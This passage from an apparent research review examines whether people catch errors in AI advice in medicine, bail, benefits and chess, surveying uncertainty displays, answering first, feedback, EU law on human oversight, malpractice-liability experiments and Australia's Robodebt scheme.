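The newest follow-up to the hedging experiment found no gain in accuracy. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions of the same kind, again with four right and four wrong AI answers. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, highlighting on uncertain words, or a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer with a score for each.

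| Display | Final answers correct | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| One score | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Highlighted words | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Diagram of arguments | 64.6% | 66.9% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Highlighting made people agree with the AI more often, but no display made them measurably better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores may be the cause, because LLMs' uncertainty estimates are often too low.

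The new study doesn't refute the 2024 result, because it used numbers and graphics instead of phrases, used a different model, and had about half as many people in each group. Together, the results suggest that a plain sentence at the start of an answer may work better than a detailed display, but nobody has compared the two formats directly.

### Alerts that leave the answer to the person

Another way to change reliance is to alert people to an important decision without recommending an answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared two kinds of signal in a chess experiment with about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI showed the best move at certain critical moments (an action signal). In others, it marked such moments as important without suggesting a move (an attention signal). Players also played some games without help.

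Both signals improved play. Action signals led to better moves at the critical moment, but players made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Attention signals helped less at the critical moment but improved later moves as well. For strong players, an attention signal provided more than 70% of the benefit of an action signal, while weaker players often needed to see the move.

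Because the advice was almost always right, the experiment shows a drawback of relying on good advice but can't measure over-reliance. Poulidis and colleagues think the suggested moves disrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. A suggested move may also belong to a plan the player hasn't understood, which would make the next position harder to play. Either problem could affect a doctor who adopts a treatment plan and has to adjust it a week later. Both matter less to a radiologist, because the next scan belongs to a different patient.

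An alert also doesn't prevent omission errors like those in Skitka's flight simulator. If a hospital replaced diagnoses with "look here" marks, doctors would be less likely to adopt a wrong diagnosis, but they could still overlook an unmarked tumour.

### The case against starting with a recommendation

Zhang (2025) argues in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* that designers rely too much on complete recommendations. A person who receives one has to work backwards from a conclusion they had no part in reaching, as well as make the decision. Pilots told Zhang that they would not trust an AI blindly, but that questioning each recommendation would burden them more than it helped.

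Zhang also found that familiarity made over-reliance worse. In an experiment, 47 people guessed professions from 50 short biographies with an AI's help. As they went on, their over-reliance grew and they spent less time on each decision. The same happened among those who did the task in ten short sessions at least an hour apart, so tiredness from one long session is unlikely to be the main cause.

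Zhang instead proposes supporting the steps that lead to a decision and leaving any recommendation until near the end. A tool for pilots choosing where to divert a flight would help them work through the options before it named an airport. A benefits tool might flag that a family's rent exceeds its reported income, or that a payslip is missing, before anyone considers whether the family qualifies.

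The argument is plausible for complicated decisions in which the person has information the AI lacks. The evidence from pilots is weaker, since it consists largely of what pilots said they wanted, and one of the studies interviewed only four. When the AI is more accurate than the person, people using it already do worse than it does alone, according to both meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, and hiding its answer could widen that gap.

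A tool could instead set out the evidence for and against each option without choosing one. The diagram tested by Villavicencio and colleagues did this only partly, because it showed opposing arguments but still gave the AI's answer. People who saw it opened the AI's links for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information. They also did fewer web searches and were less confident in their final answers. One participant saw no need to verify anything because the tool had summarised "all key information". A summary of both sides may therefore make users feel they have already checked the answer, even though one model wrote both sides and could have made the same factual mistake in each. A chatbot that favours the user's own view could also make the two sides look more unequal than they are.

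### Warnings that the AI can make mistakes

The easiest safeguard to add is a standing notice that the AI can be wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues observe that all the major chatbots carry such warnings and that users often accept wrong answers anyway. People might accept even more wrong answers without them, so this doesn't prove that the warnings are useless. But a notice that is the same for every answer can only make people more cautious about all of them, without helping them decide which to doubt.

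The random hedges in the experiment by Kim and colleagues give a rough idea of what general caution costs, because they were also unrelated to whether the answer was right. A first-person hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. For an AI that is right with probability p, the net effect is:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × 8.4 − p × 3.0

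Hedging every answer raises accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about 2.4 points. With impersonal hedges, the break-even point is about 57%. These estimates are imprecise, and Kim and colleagues saw no loss on right answers when they compared the hedged groups with the group that saw no hedges. But the same reasoning applies to any warning that reduces trust in all advice equally, because a more accurate tool gives more right advice that users might then reject.

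Warnings may also make people use a tool less. Participants who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the system again at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none.

Support meant to help people judge how far to trust an AI can also lower their trust when it should rise. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared people's trust with and without such support. With support, average trust in the AI's accuracy fell from 5.22 to 4.42 when the AI was overconfident, as it should have, and did not fall significantly when the AI's confidence was accurate. But trust also fell, from 4.99 to 4.42, when the AI was underconfident. People should have trusted that AI's answers more once they learned to distrust its confidence ratings, because it was right more often than the ratings suggested. They seem to have taken any fault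 in the ratings as a reason to doubt the advice.

### What a trial of new wording would have to measure

Chat records can't show whether a change of wording helps. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that they show what users say next but little about what users believe or decide. A hospital could test a change by randomly showing its doctors one of two versions of the same advice that differ only in how they express doubt. As in the radiology study proposed earlier, the researchers would not add errors to the tool's advice, and an independent panel would establish the correct diagnoses. The trial would also have to last long enough for doctors to get used to the new wording.

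If new wording leads doctors to reject more wrong advice, even a small increase in how often they reject right advice could cancel the benefit. Suppose the task is a yes/no decision, the tool is wrong 5% of the time, and the new wording cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 50%. That raises overall accuracy by half a percentage point. If doctors also reject an additional 0.53% of the right advice, the gain disappears.

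The benefit is much easier to detect than the loss. By a standard calculation that treats cases as independent, a trial needs about 390 wrong answers per version, or roughly 7,800 cases, to detect the fall from 60% to 50%. If doctors normally accept 95% of right advice, it needs about 31,000 right answers per version to detect a fall of half a point. A smaller trial could therefore find that the wording helped doctors catch errors but miss that their decisions were no better overall.

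## Whether thinking first, feedback or training reduces over-reliance

Some remedies for over-reliance change how people make decisions, rather than adding explanations, confidence labels or alerts. A hospital, for example, can require doctors to record a diagnosis before the software shows its own, make them wait for the advice, show it only on request, or prompt them to check doubtful cases. It can also tell them later whether they were right, or train them on the tool's mistakes.

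Answering before seeing the AI's advice, waiting for it and having to ask for it are all forms of cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely weigh each piece of an AI's advice. Instead, they rely on a general impression of the AI's competence, which an explanation can improve even if they don't read it closely.

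### Three ways to make people think

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 199 people online and showed them photographs of meals. Participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient in the photograph, so a careful person could spot the mistake.

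Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. The forcing designs made others choose first and then revise, wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image, or click a button to see the suggestion.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
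| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people without the AI still did much better than people given forcing on the meals the AI got wrong. The AI gave wrong advice on three of the 12 scored meals in each set. Forcing raised accuracy on those three by 19 points but hardly changed overall accuracy, which implies a loss of about 5 points on the other nine. That estimate is rough because it comes from rounded averages. If both effects stayed the same with an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points.

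Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked them slightly less on average, though that difference could have been due to chance. More clearly, people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that picks the design its staff prefer may therefore catch fewer of the AI's errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing helped some people more than others. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share who got both choices right from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. The second increase was not statistically significant. On the easier task of picking the ingredient, the two groups' gains were closer, at 21 and 17 percentage points.

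The three forcing designs did not differ measurably, but there is little other evidence on two of them. Of the 370 results in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, 114 came from designs in which people answered first, but only eight came from designs in which they waited for the recommendation and eight from designs in which they had to ask for it. Having to ask also carries the risk that people will consult the system less over time, as the emergency doctors in Yesil's summary did with their optional assistant.

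### Doctors who answered first

An experiment with doctors did not find the same benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. Half the participants saw the advice before each recording. The others classified the sound first and could change their answer after seeing the advice.

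Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The groups' scores changed differently across the blocks, but the groups did about equally well overall. The gap in the last block is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 points, estimated from the spread of scores. The trial is therefore fair evidence that answering first did not protect these participants, but weak evidence that it harmed them.

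Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

Among participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice, the accuracy of these first answers stayed stable across all four blocks, even in the last, where the researchers had also paired each sound with the image of a different recording. But participants became less confident in their first answers, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants wrongly doubted themselves rather than the AI.

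Such doubt was reasonable at the start. Suppose a doctor who is right 75% of the time disagrees with an AI that she believes is 96% accurate. If their errors are independent, the AI is right and she is wrong in 24% of all cases, and the reverse happens in 3%. She should therefore expect the AI to be right in eight out of nine disagreements. If she answers first, she learns that she and the AI disagree, but not which of them is right. In the meal experiment, people could check which answer was right by looking at the photograph again.

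Under the same assumptions, one doctor would struggle to notice a failing tool. If the AI's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, she will disagree with it on four or five recordings out of ten instead of three. A hospital that pooled 1,000 first answers would see disagreements rise from about 300 to 450, which is hard to miss. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions, and recorded first answers would give them the data to do it.

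Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the order of advice with a much better tool in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy US clinicians diagnosed written cases using a customised GPT-4, which presented its analysis alongside theirs and critiqued both.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Usual resources, no AI | 75% | – |
| Clinician answers first, then sees the AI's analysis | 82% | 688 seconds |
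| Clinician sees the AI's analysis first | 85% | 631 seconds |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone averaged 87% and the researchers planted no errors, so deferring to it usually helped. The trial therefore provides little evidence on how well either order protects against wrong advice.

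Whether the clinician or the AI answered first also affected the AI's output. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when clinicians had answered first and entered their answers, compared with 3% when the AI's analysis came first. A hospital that wants doctors to answer first should therefore keep their answers out of the chatbot's prompt, because a doctor may otherwise mistake her own diagnoses, repeated by the AI, for a second opinion.

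### A traffic light beside the advice

A prompt to check doubtful cases requires less of people. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial by Qazi's team. The team had earlier found that flawed ChatGPT answers misled physicians even after a 20-hour AI course. In the new trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three cases.

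Half of the physicians also received a two-part nudge, described in the trial's registration. When they opened the advice, they saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and, below it, a coloured signal for that case. The signal was based on the average confidence of three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) in the advice. It was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

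Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial's abstract doesn't report separate effects for right and wrong advice. Half of the cases had wrong advice, so 7.6 is the average of the two effects, and very different pairs of effects could have produced it. The table shows three invented examples.

| Effect when the advice is right | Effect when the advice is wrong | Net effect with a tool that is right 95% of the time |
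|---|---|---|
| +7.6 points | +7.6 points | +7.6 points |
| 0 | +15.2 points | +0.8 points |
| −5 points | +20.2 points | −3.7 points |

A hospital would want the nudge in the first case but should reject it in the third. The third case is possible because the signal turned green only at 100% confidence, so some correct advice probably carried an orange or red warning.

The nudge may also have looked more effective than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers planted the errors in the advice and three capable models had a good chance of spotting them. In ordinary use, different models often make the same mistakes, so the signal would miss some of the errors that matter most. Some of the benefit may also have come from the extra opinions behind the signal rather than from harder thinking. Still, reading a coloured light takes almost no time, so the nudge is much easier to adopt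 than cognitive forcing.

### Learning from outcomes

People might judge advice better if they found out afterwards whether it had been right, but most experiments don't tell them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback. Only ten studies told participants the correct answers.

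The table shows, in standard deviations, how people with AI performed compared with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. A negative figure means the pair did worse.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Across all the studies, the evidence that feedback matters is tentative. It is stronger where the AI explained its answers, and without explanations feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes which explanations to believe.

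This is plausible, but none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways, although adjusting for each factor in the original meta-analysis, one at a time, did not change the direction of the effect. The positive figure for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 results.

One of the ten studies, the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, counts against the idea, because its participants received feedback and explanations still brought them no significant gain. On some tasks, the person and the AI together did better than either alone, with or without explanations. A study like this therefore raises the average for "explanations with feedback" even though the explanations did not cause the good results. Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers rejected more wrong advice when they received feedback,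 but they also received payment.

### Why professionals rarely find out

Berger and colleagues note that people learn well when feedback is accurate and prompt, and when the case contains clues that predict the outcome. High-stakes decisions often meet none of these conditions.

When one kind of error is much easier to see than another, feedback could teach people to avoid the visible error and commit more of the hidden one. A radiologist who calls a patient back unnecessarily will usually learn of it from the biopsy, but a tumour she misses may come to light a year later, at another hospital. A judge may hear that a released defendant was arrested again, but nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done. A caseworker may learn from an audit that she approved a family who did not qualify, while a family she wrongly turned away may never appeal. The worse bail judges studied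 by Angelova and colleagues seem to have shifted towards the hidden error after a single violent arrest.

Outcomes are also noisy. A risk score is a probability, so a high score wasn't necessarily wrong if the child stays at home. When a tool is accurate, its errors are too rare to learn from quickly. If it is wrong in 2% of cases and staff learn the outcome of one case in ten, they will discover an average of one error per 500 cases.

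Prompt feedback isn't always enough. The physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues saw immediately whether each patient had recovered but still believed the false labels, partly because following the labels limited the evidence they saw. Agencies could address both slow and incomplete feedback by mixing old cases with established answers into people's work and telling them the same day how accurate they and the tool were. These cases would have to include families who were wrongly refused and tumours that doctors missed, since people seldom learn of such errors in their ordinary work.

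### Training

General courses about AI are the most common suggestion, but little evidence supports them. Both of Qazi's trials included only physicians who had already had AI training, so neither can show whether the training helped. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then used a chatbot in a web exercise. This kind of practice seems more promising than a lecture alone, because students can encounter wrong answers and see how convincing they look.

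Training on a particular tool's errors has a stronger rationale than a general warning, because people learn where to look for mistakes. For example, a radiologist who knows that a program often misses tumours near the edge of the image can check there. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance on a control task. However, an update to the tool can make the training out of date.

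Training in the job itself may matter more than either. The senior radiology residents who resisted wrong cancer estimates had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. But that study was small, and adjusting for work experience did not change the results of the heart-sound trial. According to Buçinca and colleagues, earlier research in clinics found that forcing doctors to think at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about biases beforehand.

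### What the extra time buys

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering first added 57 seconds per case, though this difference could have been chance. When the researchers excluded six clinicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, which would add almost 26 hours over 1,000 cases.

Suppose requiring a first answer reduces the share of wrong advice that people follow from 64% to 48%, as forcing did in the meal experiment. If the tool is wrong in 25% of cases, people avoid 40 errors per 1,000 cases and spend about 38 minutes for each error avoided. If it is wrong in 2%, they avoid about three and spend about eight hours for each. These figures combine two very different tasks and ignore any right advice that people reject. But they suggest that requiring a first answer in every case makes sense mainly for tools that are often wrong, or where a single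 error could lead to a death or to a parent losing custody of a child. In other cases, an agency could require a first answer only when the tool's confidence is low, and accept that people will still follow some wrong advice that the tool gives with high confidence. Schlicker and colleagues add that making independent judgements may keep doctors' skills from fading.

To find out whether making experts answer before they see the advice helps them, researchers would have to test it at work for months, with a tool whose errors occur naturally. They could randomly assign radiologists to see the advice immediately, to answer first, or to see the advice immediately and spend an extra minute and a half on the scan. The third group is needed because answering first may help only by slowing people down. To test feedback separately, half of each group would also receive regular reports on their past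 cases once biopsies or follow-up had settled the diagnosis.

The researchers should count both kinds of error and also compare the results with another use of the same hours, such as having a second radiologist read the most doubtful scans. If the second reader prevented more harm, forcing would be a poor use of the time even if it reduced over-reliance.

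## Whether human review works as a legal safeguard

People who check a machine's advice miss some of its errors even with extra time, feedback or training. Many laws still rely on these reviewers as a safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

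### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must usually be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human step in.

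The word "solely" lets an organisation argue that Article 22 doesn't apply once a person takes part. The EU's top court, the CJEU, considered a version of this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had turned down a woman's loan application after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked for the data behind it, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the decisions.

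The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither SCHUFA nor the lender would have had to explain the refusal. SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker, and the lender would not have known how the score worked.

A company that supplies scores therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by saying that a person makes the final decision. Whether the article applies depends on how much that person relies on the score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the court accepted the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. That finding shows that the banks' decisions usually matched the scores, but not how much the scores influenced them. To measure that influence, researchers could give loan officers past applications and hide the score on a random half. If the officers refused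 95% of low-scoring applicants when they saw the score and 60% when they didn't, seeing the score would have raised the refusal rate by 35 percentage points.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The article sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch.

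These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that these were still under negotiation when the amendment took effect.

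### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies fail to help and also do harm. They give officials and the public a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a flawed tool. They also let agencies and vendors shift the blame for its errors to frontline staff. A ban on "solely" automated decisions encourages rubber-stamping, because an agency can comply by having someone approve whatever the tool produces.

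Green's argument depends only on reviewers missing many errors, which is well supported. The claim that people can't do the job of reviewing at all is too strong. Staff at Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline followed wrong scores less often than right ones, and students in the flight simulator caught nearly half of the automated aid's failures.

The claim about false security is harder to establish. It is true only if officials adopt tools they would have rejected had they known how little the reviewers would catch. Experiments on reviewers can't show this, because they don't test how officials and legislators make choices.

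Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan, and the agency would track how often staff overrode the tool. This would stop an agency from citing a reviewer's presence as proof of safety. It would also be slow and expensive for a small county, and could leave a bad manual process in place because the agency wouldn't have to justify keeping it. Public approval may offer little protection to people whom voters distrust, such as benefit claimants.

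### What a reviewer offers besides catching errors

Human review can be defended even if it catches few errors, because a person can consider a fact that the tool has no field for, or decide that a rule would be cruel in a particular case. A person can also hear an appeal, give reasons and answer for the result. In the US, constitutional and statutory due process rules generally entitle someone who loses benefits to notice, an explanation and a hearing before a human officer, according to *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub.

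An appeal also makes errors easier to find. A reviewer who checks every case has to pick out a few wrong decisions among many right ones, whereas a claimant who appeals says what went wrong and can supply missing evidence, such as a payslip. But appeals help only those who make them. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses benefits to 500 families. If a tenth of them appeal and 80% of those win, 40 families get their benefits and 460 do not.

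Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban explain why so few claimants may succeed. Notices are often vague or contradictory, most claimants can't afford a technical expert, and many have no lawyer. Hearing officers also often defer to the algorithm, or have no other criteria to apply because the algorithm has replaced the earlier ones. Human review doesn't work as a safeguard in those hearings, because the officer formally has discretion but no practical way to use it.

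### The powers, time and information a reviewer needs

*Rethinking the Loop* sets out what reviewers of benefits decisions would need, starting with the power to change the outcome. An agency should state whether staff can replace the tool's decision entirely or only adjust it within a margin, and who is responsible for the result. Some problems need more authority than a caseworker has. If a tool regularly underestimates the home care that people with cerebral palsy need, senior staff should correct the tool rather than expect caseworkers to fix each case. This partly answers Green's worry about blame, because it makes the people who can remove a repeated error responsible for it.

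Reviewers also need enough time and managers who don't reward them for speed. An agency that handles a million claims a year and allows five minutes to review each one needs about 83,000 hours, or roughly 46 full-time staff. At 30 seconds each, it needs about five staff, but few people could check a family's documents that quickly. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban accept that oversight will probably offset some of the savings agencies hope for, and advise agencies to count that cost before adopting a tool.

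One proposal is that when an agency can't review cases on time, it should consider presuming that claimants qualify. The agency would then pay for its delays, which would give it a reason to hire enough reviewers. Some families who don't qualify would receive money, and having to repay it could leave them worse off than if they had been refused, so the policy would need to limit repayments.

The report recommends that reviewers see the original documents as well as the tool's interpretation of them, the factors and weights behind its output, its confidence, its known faults and its accuracy for different groups. Original documents let a caseworker verify an answer, but lists of factors have rarely helped people judge individual cases. The report also recommends experimenting with when staff see the tool's output. It cites a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues in which people were less swayed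 by wrong advice if they judged the case first. Judging first brought no such improvement in the heart-sound trial. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that research has not established which forms of oversight work for benefits decisions, or what training reviewers should have.

One recommendation is that managers investigate if staff suddenly start overriding an automated tool less often. This is sensible, but the override rate can't show whether staff have stopped checking the tool's recommendations or the tool has improved.

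### How malpractice law may reward agreement

A reviewer with all of these things may still be afraid to disagree. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reported on research suggesting that doctors who reject an AI's finding are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The main study, led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

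Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical suits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned each juror to one of five versions of the case. One did not mention AI, and the others varied whether an AI had found the problem and whether jurors learned its error rate. The table shows results for the brain bleed.

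| What jurors were told | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the chest case, where the patient died of lung cancer, 78.7% of participants sided against a radiologist who had rejected the AI's correct finding. Fewer did so when told the AI's error rate.

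The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the harsher verdicts may still be rational, because a doctor who has just seen a warning has more reason to look again than one who hasn't. However, jurors hear only about the warning that proved right, not about the false alarms the same doctor correctly dismissed. Telling them the error rate gives them some of that background.

As a result, the safest legal course when the AI raises an alarm is to act on it, and Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans. When the AI gives an all-clear, a radiologist who agrees and is wrong seems to face no more blame than one who worked without AI, so the threat of a lawsuit adds no reason to look for what the AI missed. The study did not include a patient who sued over needless treatment after a false alarm. The threat of such a lawsuit might give doctors a reason to question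 alarms before acting on them.

In a follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The patient's injury was the same in both cases, so jurors were rewarding the procedure itself. Hospitals may therefore adopt double reading for legal protection, whether or not it helps radiologists catch more errors.

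Liability can also depend on whether the AI's advice matches normal practice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

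Doctors who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose were rated lower than those who accepted it, by 0.71 points among US adults, 0.51 among German adults and 0.72 among German physicians. This doesn't isolate the effect of defying an AI, because these doctors had also departed from standard care. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors who accepted and rejected it received similar ratings, although only those who rejected it had given standard care, so the AI's advice seems to have excused the departure. This finding is less secure for German physicians, since the data are consistent with an advantage of up to 0.67 points for accepting the unusual advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had earlier found the same pattern using the same scenario with 2,000 US adults.

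Reading a short scenario is very different from sitting through a trial, where jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together. Bettelheim reports few legal precedents so far. These studies also measured how people assign blame, not whether fear of blame leads doctors to defer to AI. The research on judges makes that plausible, since just before an election, bail judges were more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants.

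In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. If a shield covered doctors who followed wrong advice but not those who rejected right advice, agreeing with the AI would carry even less legal risk. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, which is the shift of blame that Green describes.

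### What a regulator could measure

Regulators could test whether reviewers provide the protection that the law assumes. The simplest measure is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. An agency could plant these errors by attaching wrong advice to some of the old cases that it could also use to give staff feedback. Because the cases are closed, no family would receive a wrong decision. If 20 reviewers each handled 50 cases a day and one case in 100 contained a planted error, the agency would collect 100 results in ten working days. If reviewers caught 60 of the 100 errors, the true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%.

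The errors should copy real mistakes the tool has made, including problems it failed to flag, because reviewers may easily spot invented ones. They should also be rare, since frequent errors may make reviewers warier than usual.

The regulator would also need to know how often reviewers overturn correct advice when tested on old cases. The regulator could then compare their results with those of colleagues who decided the same cases without advice.

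Other measures would test the defence based on appeals and discretion. A regulator could record how many refused claimants appeal, how long they wait and how often they win. An independent panel could then re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If the panel found many wrong refusals, the right to appeal would be protecting too few people. The panel could also examine decisions that reviewers changed because of a fact the tool lacked, and compare how often reviewers made such exceptions for different groups.

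## Automated advice in benefit programmes: the record and a caseworker trial

Human review and appeals protect people only if they correct a mistake before it does serious damage, and people who depend on benefits often can't wait for a correction. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). That is less than half the country's food poverty line of R855. Someone without savings who wrongly loses the grant may go hungry that month, and a back payment six months later doesn't change that.

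Claimants also rarely choose the tool. A patient who distrusts a hospital's software can sometimes get a second opinion elsewhere, but a family that needs food aid has to deal with the one agency that provides it. The Star's *Trump's AI push raises red flags for poorest Americans* (2025) quotes Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy who needs help with preparing food, washing and other daily tasks. After experiencing machine-based decisions about her care, she said that "a person should be there making the decisions".

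Contesting a decision can be even harder, because claimants may not know that a tool was involved, and some appeal systems don't let them submit the document that would prove it wrong.

Decisions made without AI are often wrong too. The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) helps roughly 36 million people buy food. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that overpayments and underpayments came to 10.62% of the program's benefits in fiscal year 2025, mostly because of honest mistakes. A good tool could therefore help many claimants, and rejecting its advice could also harm them.

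### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple automation, not AI. It compared the income people reported to the benefits agency each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. When the two didn't match, the system could spread the annual figure evenly across the year and calculate a debt from the average.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. They earned A$26,000 over the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would make it look as if they had hidden A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight on benefits, even though they had reported their income correctly.

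Staff used to investigate such mismatches before raising a debt, for example by asking employers for pay records. Robodebt removed most of that work and left claimants to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. The government had unlawfully claimed money from more than 400,000 people.

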